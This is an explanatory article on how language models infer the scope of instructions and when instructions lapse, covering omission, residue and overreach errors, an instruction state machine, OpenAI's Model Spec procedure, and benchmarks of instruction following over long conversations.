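# Teaching language models to keep instructions to the task they were given for

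## What it means for an instruction to have a scope

The scope of an instruction is the set of tasks, outputs, tools, phases or turns to which the person who wrote it means it to apply. People steer language models mostly with instructions in ordinary language, such as "be brief", "use the company template" or "leave the customer database alone", and they nearly always have particular work in mind. "Be brief" may be meant for one question or for the whole afternoon, and the template is presumably for letters rather than spreadsheets.

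People seldom state an instruction's scope, so the model has to infer it. Models make mistakes both by dropping instructions that still apply and by continuing to follow ones that have expired or never covered the current task.

### How instructions reach a model

What a model writes depends on its training and on the text in front of it, called its context. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that turn input into output. After training a model on general text, developers usually fine-tune it by collecting examples of good answers and adjusting the weights to make similar answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a program or another model grades them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to favour the answers with higher grades. Both methods can make a model better at following instructions in general, but an instruction that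 a user has just typed reaches the model only through the context.

Several people and programs contribute to that context. *IHDec* (2026), a paper on conflicting instructions in long conversations, gives the input at turn T as

$$P_T = [S; H; U_T; D_T]$$

where the semicolons mean that one piece follows another in a single text. S is the system prompt, which an operator (the business that deploys the model) places before the conversation to set the model's role and rules. H is the history of earlier messages and replies, U_T is the user's new message, and D_T stands for any documents that the software has fetched. A turn runs from a user's message to the model's final reply. Labels mark which piece came from whom, but the model takes in one long sequence of tokens.

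Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models that use tools in a loop on their own. The software around the model, which assembles its input, runs its tools and limits its actions, is called the harness. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the input to the model, which returns either a final reply or a request to run a tool. After a tool request, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the input and calls the model again. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

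The input also contains text before the user starts typing. Codex first inserts a message about file and network permissions, then any instructions from the developer's settings, then user instructions gathered from several sources, then a note on the working directory. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, another coding agent, lists a system prompt that the user never sees, followed by notes that the model saved in earlier sessions. A user may therefore be working under rules that someone else wrote, or that the user wrote months ago.

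The harness sends this whole text again at every turn, as Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* explains. Providers often store the computation for the unchanged beginning of the text, which saves money, but the model still works from the same text. So at turn 40, an instruction from turn 3 is a sentence much earlier in the text, and the model has to work out again whether the instruction applies.

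A withdrawn instruction normally stays in the model's input. Bolin reports that when someone changes the permissions in the middle of a Codex session, the harness adds a new permissions message at the end and leaves the old one in place, because it can reuse stored computation only if the beginning of the text stays identical. The input then contains two sets of permissions in the same format, and the model has to treat the later one as current.

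The text of a conversation can grow only until it fills the context window, which is the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one call, counting both input and output. Anthropic's *Context windows* says the limit is up to a million tokens for the company's current models, and that accuracy and recall fall as the text gets longer. When a conversation nears the limit, many harnesses use compaction, which replaces earlier parts with a summary. In Anthropic's apps, the software holds back the user's next message, has the model summarise everything so far, replaces the history with the summary, and then passes the message on. If an instruction appeared only in that history and the summary leaves it out, the model can no longer follow it except by luck.

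### Content and scope

An instruction has content, which is what to do, and a scope, which is where and when to do it. *When Instructions Change* (Yang, 2026) represents each instruction as a record with separate fields for content and scope, along with fields for who gave it, at which turn, and whether it is currently active. The scope can be the whole session, the current turn, the next k turns, or as long as some condition holds. These options mostly cover when an instruction applies, but people also limit instructions by place, and it helps to distinguish five kinds of limit.

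The simplest limit on an instruction's scope is the task it was given for. If a user asks for a formal tone in a cover letter and then asks for a shopping list, the request for formality doesn't apply to the list.

A limit on which outputs an instruction covers is easier to miss, because one turn can produce several outputs. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it changes on the user's machine, yet every turn also ends with a message to the user. An office agent might produce a reply, a document and an email sent by a tool call, all within a minute. An instruction to write like a pirate probably applies only to the reply, and if the document is also written that way, the fault is known as persona bleed.

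The permissions message in Codex is an example of an instruction limited by tool. It describes a sandbox, a closed-off area where commands run, which covers only the command-line tool that Codex provides. Tools that the user connects from outside have to enforce their own restrictions. A model would misread the message if it applied the sandbox rules to every tool, or if it took the lack of a sandbox elsewhere as permission to do anything.

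Limits by phase and by time often come together. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's description of how it wants its models to behave, has an example in which a user asks for a business trip to London. The assistant lists the flights, the hotel and a budget of $4,000, and asks for confirmation before it books anything. Until the user answers, the job is in a planning phase, in which the assistant may search but not pay. The plan also has a time limit, because the assistant promises to finish all reservations within 24 hours. "Just this once" and "for the next three replies" are also limits by time.

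Scope is separate from authority, which determines who may give an instruction and whose instruction prevails in a conflict. It is also separate from capability, which is whether the model can carry out the instruction.

OpenAI's document ranks sources of instructions by authority, with the company's own fixed rules at the top, then system messages, developers and users, and finally a set of defaults that context is enough to override. Tool results have no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction grants it. A model could apply this ranking correctly every time and still misjudge an instruction's scope. If a user asks for a short summary and later for a long report, both requests have the same rank, so the ranking doesn't determine whether the summary's length limit also applies to the report.

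OpenAI replaced that version of the document in October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged. OpenAI added several pages on context, asking the model to use a user's history without overgeneralising from it or overriding the details of the request. That guidance is about scope, though OpenAI does not use the word.

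### An office agent

Suppose an office agent can read files, write documents and send email. In the morning its user gives it three instructions: "Answer in French," "Keep today's summary under 100 words," and "Send no email until I have approved the list of recipients."

The first is a standing instruction, which holds until someone changes it, and it covers the agent's answers to the user. The second covers one task on one day. The third is a conditional instruction about a single tool, and it applies only while the list is unapproved. Four requests follow during the day.

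| Later request | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|
| Write today's summary. | The agent replies with a summary in French of fewer than 100 words. |
| Get the invitations to Thursday's meeting ready. | The agent drafts the invitations and a list of recipients, asks in French for approval of the list, and sends nothing. |
| The list is fine, send them. | The agent sends the invitations without asking again and confirms in French. |
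| Write a full report on the project for the London office, in English, as a document. | The agent writes the report in English at whatever length it needs, and tells the user in French that it is ready. |

The second request rules out only sending the invitations, so the agent may still draft them, and it would be of little use if it refused to work on them at all. The last request requires two languages in one turn, because the report and the message announcing it are different outputs.

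The user never said which language the invitations should be in. "Answer in French" does not obviously apply to an email to somebody else, so a sensible agent would go by the recipients or ask. A wrong guess in a draft does little harm, but guessing wrong about whether the list has been approved is more serious because nobody can recall a sent email. For such unclear cases, OpenAI's 2025 document advises more caution the less the model could undo.

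### Three ways to get it wrong

An instruction is in force at a given turn if the model should be following it then. Yang distinguishes two errors. Omission is violating an instruction that is still in force, as when the office agent drafts the invitations and sends them straight away. Residue is continuing to follow an instruction that has expired or been replaced or withdrawn, as when the agent holds the emails back and asks for approval again after the user has approved the list.

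A third error, overreach, is applying a live instruction to a task, tool or output outside its scope. The office agent overreaches if it cuts the London report to 90 words because of the summary's word limit. The limit is still live that afternoon, since the user might ask for a second version of the summary, but it never covered the report. If the agent keeps the next day's summary under 100 words because of the same limit, the error is residue, because the limit was only for one day. A model that tracked live instructions perfectly would avoid residue but could still overreach.

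Some stale rules fall under none of these headings. In *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, Illingworth (2026) describes telling an AI research tool to fetch only peer-reviewed work. Much of the most useful material in the field then began to appear as preprints and company papers, and for months the tool filtered it out. The rule was still in force because nobody had withdrawn it or given it an end date, so the remedy was for its author to delete it. The case resembles residue in one respect: there was no error message, and the only symptom was missing papers.

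This is a problem for testing. Tests of instruction following usually list the instructions in force and count how many the model's output satisfies. The next day's summary, for example, is 80 words long and in good French. Of the three morning instructions, only the one about French applies to it, so it scores one out of one. The 90-word report is in English, as the user asked, and also gets a full score.

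Some designs rule out residue from the start. *ImpRIF* (2026), a paper on training models to follow complex instructions, includes generated conversations in which the user adds requirements at each turn and the model must also comply with all the earlier ones. Apart from conflicts planted in the last turn of some conversations, no requirement lapses, so a model that never stopped following an instruction would do very well.

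Yang therefore also checks the instructions that have lapsed. The score for a turn is the average satisfaction of the instructions in force, minus 0.2 times the share of lapsed instructions that the output still follows. If the old word limit counts as still followed, the 80-word summary scores 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8, below the 0.95 Yang requires for an acceptable answer.

The summary's length alone doesn't show whether the model is still following the old limit, because the summary may be short only because little happened that day. Yang gives the example of a user who raises a limit of 500 words to 800. An answer of 400 words satisfies both limits, so it is no evidence that the model is still following the old one, and Yang doesn't score it as a failure. Lapsed prohibitions are harder to judge. Once a user withdraws a ban on the first person, an answer without "I" may reflect the old ban, or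 the model may just have had no reason to use the word. Yang leaves such cases out of the count, and they make up 37.8% of the lapsed instructions in the data. To include them, a tester would have to run the same request many times with and without the old instruction in the history and compare the results.

Yang's penalty does not catch overreach, because it applies only to lapsed instructions and the limit on the London report is still live. A scorer that checks every live instruction against every output could even reward the error, by giving the 90-word report a point for being under 100 words. To catch overreach, a test has to include requests that a live instruction does not cover, and check that the instruction did not affect the result.

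## When an instruction stops applying

To avoid omission and residue, a model must work out at every turn which instructions still apply. This is hard because users often use the same words to end instructions in different ways. "Skip the table" could cancel a rule about tables permanently or suspend it for one reply.

A user who has written "reply in Chinese" replaces that instruction by later writing "reply in English from now on". "You can forget about the risk notes" withdraws an instruction without replacing it. "Skip the table this once" makes a temporary exception to a standing instruction. An instruction can also expire without a further message, as "keep the next three replies short" does after the third reply. A conditional instruction such as "add a risk note whenever a price comes up" is dormant as long as no price comes up.

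| | What stops the instruction | Does another instruction take its place? | Does it come back by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | A later instruction on the same point | Yes | No |
| Withdrawal | A message that cancels it | No | No |
| Temporary exception | A later instruction with a short scope | Yes, for a while | Yes, when the exception ends |
| Expiry | The end of its own scope | No | No |
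| Dormancy | Its condition does not hold | No | Yes, when the condition holds |

Mistakes about the last column can persist. A model that mistakes a temporary exception for a withdrawal won't resume following the original instruction until the user notices and repeats it. Exceptions and dormancy both end with the instruction applying again, but an exception is introduced in a later message, whereas a dormant instruction was limited from the start.

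### The instruction state machine

Yang turns these distinctions into a formalism, the Instruction State Machine. A state machine is always in one of a fixed list of states and moves between them by fixed rules. Here every instruction has its own state, which is one field in a record:

$$i = (\text{id}, \text{content}, \text{source}, \text{origin}, \text{scope}, \text{status}, \text{by}, \text{cond})$$

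The source is the system prompt, the user or the assistant, and the origin is the turn in which the instruction first appeared. The "by" field identifies the instruction that caused the latest status change, and "cond" contains the trigger of a conditional instruction.

The status takes one of six values. An active instruction is in force. Revoked, expired and dormant correspond to withdrawal, expiry and dormancy. Superseded covers both replacement and temporary exception. Conflict marks an instruction overruled by one with higher authority. From the statuses, Yang derives two sets for each turn. The active set, A, holds the instructions in force at that turn. The inactive set, I, holds those marked superseded, revoked or expired. A correct reply satisfies everything in A and reflects nothing in I. Dormant and conflict instructions belong to neither set. Conflict instructions are left out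 to avoid double counting. In Yang's data, 78.6% of them are incompatible with some active instruction, so a reply that follows one of these already loses points for violating the active instruction. Because dormant instructions are also left out, neither set covers the mistake of adding a risk note when no price has come up.

Seven actions move instructions between these states. A user can add an instruction, which becomes active immediately, or a conditional instruction, which starts out dormant and is active only while its condition holds. Overriding an instruction marks it superseded, and revoking it marks it revoked. An exception also marks the old instruction superseded, but when the exception's scope ends, the exception expires and the old instruction becomes active again. Expiry is also a separate action. The seventh action, reaffirming, repeats an instruction that is already in force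 and changes nothing. Yang includes it to catch models that wrongly detect a conflict.

One of Yang's examples is a six-turn dialogue under a system prompt that forbids quoting internal prices. The table tracks each instruction through the dialogue, assuming no price comes up before turn 5.

| Instruction | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never quote internal prices (system prompt) | Active | Active | Active | Active | Active | Active |
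| Reply in Chinese | Active | Active | Superseded | Superseded | Superseded | Superseded |
| Present results as a table | Active | Active | Active | Superseded | Active | Active |
| Add a risk note whenever a price comes up | | Dormant | Dormant | Dormant | Revoked | Revoked |
| Reply in English from now on | | | Active | Active | Active | Active |
| Skip the table this once and write a paragraph | | | | Active | Expired | Expired |
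| Give the internal prices directly | | | | | | Conflict |

At turn 6, three instructions are in A, three are in I and one is in neither. A correct reply is in English, puts any results in a table, leaves out the internal prices and has no risk note. A model that kept every instruction since turn 1 would have conflicting instructions about which language to use and whether to include a table.

The column for turn 4 shows that the model needs more than the status. "Reply in Chinese" and "present results as a table" are both superseded, but only the second will apply again. To tell them apart, the model has to check whether the instruction named in the "by" field has a limited scope.

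The seven actions also don't settle whether revoking an instruction should restore the one it replaced. Suppose the user writes at turn 7, "Forget what I said about English." The machine marks the English instruction revoked, but no action restores the Chinese one, so the conversation has no language rule. Some users would mean that, but others would expect Chinese again, and the model would have to guess or ask.

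### Authority and being in force

The request for internal prices at turn 6 is the newest instruction in the dialogue, and the user has not withdrawn it, but it is not in force because the operator's rule outranks it. An instruction's authority therefore helps determine whether it is in force. But authority depends on who gave the instruction and normally stays the same for the whole conversation, while whether the instruction is in force can change at any turn. The rule about tables and the rule about risk notes came from the same user with the same authority, but by turn 6 only the rule about tables is in force.

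Research on the instruction hierarchy concerns whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict. The name comes from a 2024 paper by Wallace and colleagues, which ranks system messages above user messages and user messages above the output of tools. Later benchmarks test how well models follow such a ranking. Yang interprets the negative results of one of them, *Control Illusion* (2026), as a sign that labels for who is speaking do not by themselves convey priority. Other researchers have tried to strengthen the ranking by changing how the model represents its input, how it picks each next word, or what it is rewarded for in training. Nearly all of this work assumes the ranking stays fixed within a session. IHDec is among the few exceptions that study the hierarchy together with changes over many turns.

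### OpenAI's rule for finding applicable instructions

OpenAI (2025) covers both properties in one procedure, which its models are supposed to follow for each request. The model first collects candidate instructions, meaning everything in the Model Spec and every instruction in the plain text of system, developer and user messages. Quoted text doesn't count, so if a user pastes an email that ends with "please reply in German", that sentence is not a candidate. Each candidate has the authority of the message it came from.

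The model then filters out the candidates that do not apply. It drops an instruction that conflicts with the letter or intent of an applicable instruction with higher authority, or that looks like a mistake. It also drops an instruction if a later message at the same level contradicts it, overrides it or "otherwise makes it irrelevant", for instance by changing the context of the request.

OpenAI says that when the model cannot tell whether a message is a follow-up question or a new subject, it should lean towards assuming that the earlier context is still relevant, as long as that is plausible. The model should also use common-sense cues, including how much time has passed between messages.

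This is the procedure as of October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention no change to it in the December 2025 or August 2026 editions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the 29 October 2026 edition has an updated chain of command, but Mowshowitz found the ranking itself fundamentally unchanged.

The procedure describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but they follow it imperfectly. In OpenAI's own tests of compliance with the whole Model Spec, GPT-4o scored 72%, and four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 scored between 82% and 89%. Those figures cover everything from tone to safety, so they don't show how well the models handle superseded instructions.

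### Hard cases

The state machine has an action for "just this once", but it can end the exception too early. In the dialogue above, the exception lasts for one turn. Suppose the user reads the paragraph at turn 4 and writes at turn 5, "Make that shorter." The exception has expired and the rule about tables is active again, so under the state machine the model should turn the shortened paragraph into a table, which is plainly not what the user wants. The exception was for one piece of text, which took two turns to finish. Yang's scope field could express this as a condition ("while we are working on that paragraph"), though a count of turns could not. OpenAI's presumption works better here, since "make that shorter" is obviously a follow-up. The 2025 procedure has no explicit step for restoring the rule about tables afterwards. It doesn't strictly need one, because the model runs the filter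 again for each request, but the model still has to notice when the exception no longer applies.

An unannounced change of subject is harder. After turn 6, the user asks what to buy for a colleague who is retiring. In Yang's example, the rule about tables holds throughout the session, so the user gets gift ideas in a table. Under OpenAI's rule, the new subject may have made the table instruction irrelevant, but a table of gift ideas would not be absurd, so the presumption might keep the instruction in force. The instruction to reply in English should certainly still apply. Because a change of subject can end one instruction without ending another, a presumption about "earlier context" as a whole is too coarse, and the model has to decide about each instruction separately.

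The state machine could handle this correctly if the rule about tables had the condition "while we are discussing the results". The rule would then be inactive during the talk about presents and active again afterwards. But somebody would have had to guess that condition at turn 1, when the user wrote only "present results as a table". The formalism is a good way to record a judgement about an instruction's scope, but it gives little help in making that judgement.

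The state machine counts turns, so it treats a two-week pause before the user returns the same as a two-second one. OpenAI's rule does take time into account, presumably on the view that a longer gap makes a fresh start more likely. A model can use that cue only if the harness writes the date into the text, because the message format in the same edition has fields for the role, recipient, content, settings and end of turn, but none for the time of sending. Even with dates, a long gap doesn't affect all instructions equally. "Keep today's summary under 100 words" no longer applies the next morning, while the ban on internal prices still applies after two weeks.

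When a user raises a word limit from 500 to 800, the new limit replaces the old one without contradicting it, since an answer of up to 500 words satisfies both. A model that dropped earlier instructions only when later ones contradicted them would therefore never write more than 500 words. OpenAI's rule avoids this by listing "overrides" separately from "contradicts". Yang likewise separates implicit overrides from instructions of the same type that can both hold, such as a minimum and a maximum length. A model has to infer from the user's purpose whether a new instruction replaces the earlier one or applies alongside it. Testing this with the word limits requires a request whose best answer is between 500 and 800 words long.

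Under both accounts, a withdrawn prohibition, such as the lifted ban on the first person, clearly no longer applies. The only difficulty is testing whether a model has dropped it, and an instruction's wording is a poor guide to whether it has this problem. Yang found that 60.2% of the instructions containing a negation word still require something a tester can observe. An example would be "Don't use bullet points, write full paragraphs."

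### Why a low rank is not the same as withdrawal

One might hope to manage without statuses by giving every instruction a priority and moving the outdated ones to the bottom. Yang argues that this cannot work, because an instruction of low priority only loses when it competes with another, whereas a withdrawn one should leave no trace in the output. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Under a priority ranking, a model sets an instruction aside only when it conflicts with one of higher rank.
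2. So the model follows any instruction that conflicts with nothing, however low its rank.
3. When a user withdraws an instruction, there may be nothing left in the conversation that conflicts with it.
4. A model should not follow a withdrawn instruction.

Ranking instructions therefore won't make a model drop all the ones it should. For example, it should drop the instruction to add a risk note, but from turn 5 on, adding one doesn't conflict with writing in English, using a table or keeping the internal prices secret. Even if the note ranks last, the model still adds it whenever a price comes up.

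"Leave no trace" in the fourth premise is too strong as a general rule, because a model may have its own reasons for doing what the user no longer demands. If a user withdraws a request for a formal tone and then asks for a letter to a judge, the letter should be formal anyway. Withdrawal requires only that the old instruction make no difference to the output. The argument works just as well with this weaker premise.

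The third premise is easier to dispute. A withdrawal is itself a message, and a ranking could put later messages first, so that "No more risk notes" counts as a new instruction that conflicts with the old one and overrides it. A ranking by authority, and then by recency within each level, also puts English above Chinese at turn 3 and the operator's ban above the user's request at turn 6. This ranking is close to OpenAI's procedure and much simpler than a record with eight fields. It handles everything in the six-turn dialogue correctly except the table.

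Ranking instructions by recency alone can give the wrong result, however. "Skip the table this once and write a paragraph" is the latest instruction on format, so the model would write a paragraph at turn 5, turn 6 and every later turn, even though the exception was meant to apply once. Raising the word limit would have no effect. "At most 800 words" is later and ranks higher, but it doesn't conflict with "at most 500 words", so the model would follow both and stay within 500. Lifting a rule might not change anything either. "You may use the first person again" doesn't require the model to use it, so the model could keep avoiding the first person without violating the newer instruction.

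A ranking could be extended to handle each of these problems. It could give the exception a high rank for a single turn, or set a cutoff below which the model ignores an instruction altogether. Either change would work, but something would then have to decide when the turn is over or which instructions fall below the cutoff, and that is the same information as the status, stored as a number. OpenAI's rule already goes beyond a ranking in this way, since whether a later message makes an earlier instruction irrelevant has to be decided by judgement rather than by comparing ranks.

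The argument succeeds against rankings that apply only when instructions conflict, but it doesn't show that a model needs an explicit table of statuses. Yang trains models to write out such a table before they answer, but a model might instead work out from the conversation, each time, which instructions still apply.

### Which way to lean when in doubt

Since people rarely announce that an instruction has lapsed, a model needs a default. OpenAI's 2025 rule presumes persistence. The alternative is to presume expiry, so that an instruction lapses with its task unless the user said it was meant to last. Either default will sometimes be wrong, and the sensible choice depends on what the errors cost. Let p be the probability that the instruction is still in force, C_O the cost of omission and C_R the cost of residue. Continuing to follow the instruction has the lower expected cost when

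$$p \cdot C_O > (1 - p) \cdot C_R, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{C_R}{C_O + C_R}$$

If omission would do nine times as much harm as residue, the model should keep following the instruction whenever there is more than a one in ten chance that it still applies. The ban on internal prices and the office agent's rule against sending email before the user has approved the list are similar cases, because breaking either rule too soon could do irreversible harm, while keeping it too long usually leads to one irritated message from the user. With the table of gift ideas, both mistakes would do little harm, and about the same amount, so the model should follow whichever reading is more likely.

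For permissions, unlike restrictions, the worse mistake is to assume that the instruction still applies. Suppose a user tells the agent to send this week's invitations without asking. If the agent wrongly assumes that the permission has lapsed, it asks an unnecessary question. If it wrongly assumes that the permission still holds, it may send something the user never wanted anyone to see. So persistence is a good default for restrictions but a bad one for permissions. OpenAI's presumption, as worded in 2025, doesn't distinguish between them, though the company's separate advice to be more careful with actions that are hard to undo partly makes up for this.

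How much harm a leftover instruction does also depends on whether anyone will notice it. Within one conversation, the user can scroll up, see the old instruction and cancel it. An instruction that carries over into other conversations is easy to forget, as Illingworth's months of missing preprints showed, and the harm adds up in the meantime. It therefore makes sense that the October 2026 edition takes the opposite approach across conversations. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a model should not store a request made in one context as a lasting preference unless the user says so.

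A model can also avoid guessing silently. KIberblick reports that the new edition asks the model to state its assumption or check with the user when a matter is unclear, sensitive or expensive. A question stops the work until somebody answers it, which is a serious drawback for an agent making hundreds of tool calls. A short note such as "I have kept the table format" lets the work continue, and the user has to reply only if the assumption was wrong. An agent about to send an email should ask, because a note would come too late.

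## What happens to instructions over long conversations

Models follow an instruction less reliably as a conversation gets longer, even when nobody has changed or withdrawn it. Kenneth Li and colleagues measured this instability in 2024. Newer tests cover more turns and more models, and some change the instructions during the conversation. Nearly all of them measure omission, where a model fails to follow an instruction that still applies. Only a few measure residue, where a model keeps following an instruction that no longer applies.

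### Fifty turns of standing instructions

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of omission. It is a benchmark of 1,400 simulated conversations with 50 turns each. The researchers used a language model to collect instructions about form and style, such as a ban on pronouns, from a million real chats. They kept 1,446 instructions that met three conditions: the instruction suited most tasks, models usually broke it when not asked to follow it, and several judge models agreed on whether a reply followed it. For each of 200 fictional people, they generated 50 questions that the person might ask an assistant during daily activities, then ran the same questions under seven schedules of instructions.

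A reply counts as correct only if it satisfies every instruction in force at that turn. Another language model judges this, and it was right about 93.6% of replies whose correctness the researchers already knew. Most of its mistakes were marking correct replies as wrong, so the scores are probably a little too low throughout. That shouldn't affect the comparison between turn 1 and turn 50, because the model judges each turn separately.

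The researchers tested ten models with public weights and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which did best.

| Schedule | Average fall in accuracy, turn 1 to turn 50 | Fall for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One instruction at turn 1 | 26% | 11–12% |
| Three instructions at turn 1 | 38% | 25% |
| One at turn 1, then two more, 5 or 10 turns apart | 63% | 40% |
| Up to three at a time, added or replaced at random points | 27% | 9% |

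The 63% overstates the effect of time, because it comes from comparing a turn with one instruction to a turn with three. A model that follows each instruction 80% of the time, independently, follows all three only 51% of the time. A fairer comparison is between conversations with the same three instructions in force. Even then, models did worse when the user gave the instructions one by one than when the user gave them all at the start.

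In the remaining schedules, a new instruction replaces the old one every 5 or 10 turns. Accuracy returns to its turn 1 level at each replacement, even at turn 41, so a long history doesn't stop a model from following a new instruction. But accuracy then tends to fall faster than it did after turn 1.

Part of the decline may have occurred because instructions from turn 1 were missing from the input. The researchers cut off the oldest turns when a conversation outgrew a model's context window. This cannot explain the decline under the random schedule, where every instruction in force is at most about 15 turns old and accuracy still fell by 27% on average. Only Gemini and the largest Qwen model stayed above 70% throughout, and most of the others were below 60% by turn 50. The test did not include the strongest models of 2026, which may well do better.

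SEQUOR scores only the instructions in force, so it doesn't measure residue.

### Tasks that arrive in pieces

In SEQUOR each question is complete in itself, and only the instructions carry over. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) studies tasks that the user explains bit by bit. One is a school maths problem about how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs while some melt. The model gets either the whole problem in one message, or the question first and then one fact per turn. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower when the information came in pieces.

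When models received all the pieces in one message as a list, they reached 95.1% of their original performance, so the wording of the pieces didn't cause the drop in conversation. Each model attempted each task ten times, and its best attempts got only 16% worse in conversation, while the gap between its best and worst attempts more than doubled. So the models could often still solve the problem, but they did so much less consistently.

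Laban and Hayashi propose early commitment as the main cause. A model offers a full solution before the user has finished, fills the gaps with guesses, and then builds on that solution instead of starting again. They also point to long replies, which introduce more assumptions, and to neglect of the middle turns. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models misread what users intend and haven't lost capability. The two accounts overlap a good deal, since committing early is one way of misreading a user who hasn't finished.

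Newer models still do worse when a task is given in pieces. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 414 tasks. Average accuracy fell from 91.7% with the whole task in one message to 55.4% with the task in pieces. That 36-point loss compares with 34 points for GPT-4o on the same four kinds of task in the earlier study. The losses varied widely, however. On code, three of the newer models lost three points or fewer. On database queries, five of the eight scored above 92% with the whole task and between 42% and 43% with the task in pieces. Such uniform scores suggest that something in the split tasks, or in the scoring, accounts for part of the loss.

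Both figures include failures other than forgotten instructions. Sometimes the final answer ignores an earlier requirement, such as one from turn 2, but in many cases the model combines the facts badly.

### Whether the decline levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift settles at a stable level and doesn't keep growing. They measure it as the distance between the tested model and GPT-4.1, which serves as a reference. At turn t, both models get the same conversation, and each assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The divergence is

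$$D_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t \parallel p_t)$$

where q_t stands for the tested model's probabilities and p_t for GPT-4.1's. It is zero if the two agree exactly. The researchers tested three open models on an eight-turn rewriting task with fixed rules on length, tone and layout, and on about ten turns of simulated customer service in which the model played the customer. The divergence moved up and down within a band. In the customer service test, reminding the model of its goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence by 6–12% and raised a judge's score for staying on task by 16–27%.

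To estimate the stable level, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t$$

The change is zero at D = −a/b, and a negative b means that high values tend to come down again. But b would be negative even if nothing were pulling the model back. If the divergence varied randomly around a fixed average, an unusually high turn would usually be followed by a lower one, and b would be about −1. Without reminders, the estimates of b for GPT-4.1 and the two Llama models are −0.96, −1.05 and −1.43. These fit a flat average over eight turns but are hardly evidence of a restoring force, and eight turns are too few to reveal a slow decline. Reminders didn't always lower the estimated level, which rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the larger Llama model.

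Distance from GPT-4.1 is also a poor measure of how well a model follows instructions. In the rewriting task, the user keeps asking for things that break the original rules, such as a personal anecdote in a formal text, so the test mixes dropped instructions with conflicts over whose instructions take priority.

Varshney and Yadav (2026) measured obedience directly in *StateWise*, using Llama-3.1-8B, a model Dongre and colleagues had also tested. The model followed 88.7% of the instructions in force at the first turn and 65.3% at the eighth. Together with SEQUOR's results over 50 turns, this makes it unlikely that omission generally levels off early. The finding that reminders help has held up better.

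### Drift in real working sessions

Simulated chats are much shorter than the sessions in which people use coding agents. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for persona drift in three real Claude Code sessions of between 3,700 and 9,700 turns. Nobody had assigned the model a persona, so they measured the loss of its default manner. For example, a model asked early on about its favourite programming language replies that it has no preferences, but after hours of debugging it picks Python and explains why.

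The researchers copied the session at a chosen point, asked the copy an unrelated question, and then discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect the session. A judge model rated each reply from 0 (fully drifted) to 3 (the usual assistant manner). For comparison, the researchers asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length. For 17 of 23 models, the ratings on five coding questions were at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the filler. The largest gap was 1.0, and a few models had no gap.

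The filler shows that length alone doesn't cause the change. It is less clear whether the change is gradual. Some models showed the gap at turn 1, others only after tens of turns, and one never did. A model that has changed its manner by turn 1 is reacting to the content of the session, so "drift" is a misleading word for it. Only one of the three sessions was mainly coding; the others were work on a manuscript and on documents.

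The change in manner can affect how well models follow instructions. When the researchers asked for a single command with no introduction or formatting, four Anthropic models complied much less often after the real session than after the filler, and their replies were at least ten times as long. The instruction was new, so the models can't have lost track of it. Models from other companies didn't have this problem. When the models had tools and continued the session's work, the real history even helped them choose the right details for the next tool call.

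A reminder of about 80 tokens, with one sentence on the model's role and one example of the right format, restored the usual manner in nearly all the models. It also raised the ratings of models that hadn't drifted, so a higher rating after a reminder doesn't prove that the model had drifted.

### Separating the causes

As a conversation grows, an instruction moves further back in the text, other instructions appear, and the model's own replies accumulate. To find out which of these changes makes the model handle the instruction worse, experimenters have to vary one and hold the others constant.

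**Number of instructions.** Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write a short essay that followed 10 to 160 simple rules, such as starting with a given word or avoiding certain words. Each test was a single request with no prior conversation. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of its essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40, and none with 80. No model exceeded 2% with 80 rules.

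Some decline is inevitable, since breaking one rule is enough to make an essay imperfect. But if Sonnet 5 had followed each rule as reliably at 80 rules as at 10, about 60% of its essays would still have been perfect. Adding rules therefore makes each one less likely to be followed, even without the effects of distance or earlier replies. The number of rules can't explain why accuracy falls by 26% in SEQUOR's simplest schedule, which only ever has one instruction.

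In a second experiment, Eliav filled the input with invented facts and asked about them. All five models answered at least 98% of the questions correctly in texts of up to about 64,000 tokens, which is probably longer than most 50-turn chats. Models can therefore easily find an old sentence when asked about it, but following it unprompted is harder. *Dead text or binding clause?* (Zhu, 2026) cites work by Kruthof in which models correctly restate rules while breaking them. The model can still retrieve the instruction but fails to apply it, so "forgetting" is the wrong word for this.

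A model's earlier replies can contribute to its later errors. In an experiment in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), models received maths problems in pieces, and deleting their earlier replies while keeping everything the user wrote restored part of the lost performance. In *IHDec*, replacing the model's earlier replies with a stock sentence improved compliance with the instruction hierarchy. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) traces 70–90% of errors in multi-turn tasks to something in the model's previous replies.

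Deleting or replacing replies usually shortens the text too, so these results don't fully separate the effect of the replies from the effect of length. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) introduces a finer method that changes one reply at a time and replays the user's recorded messages.
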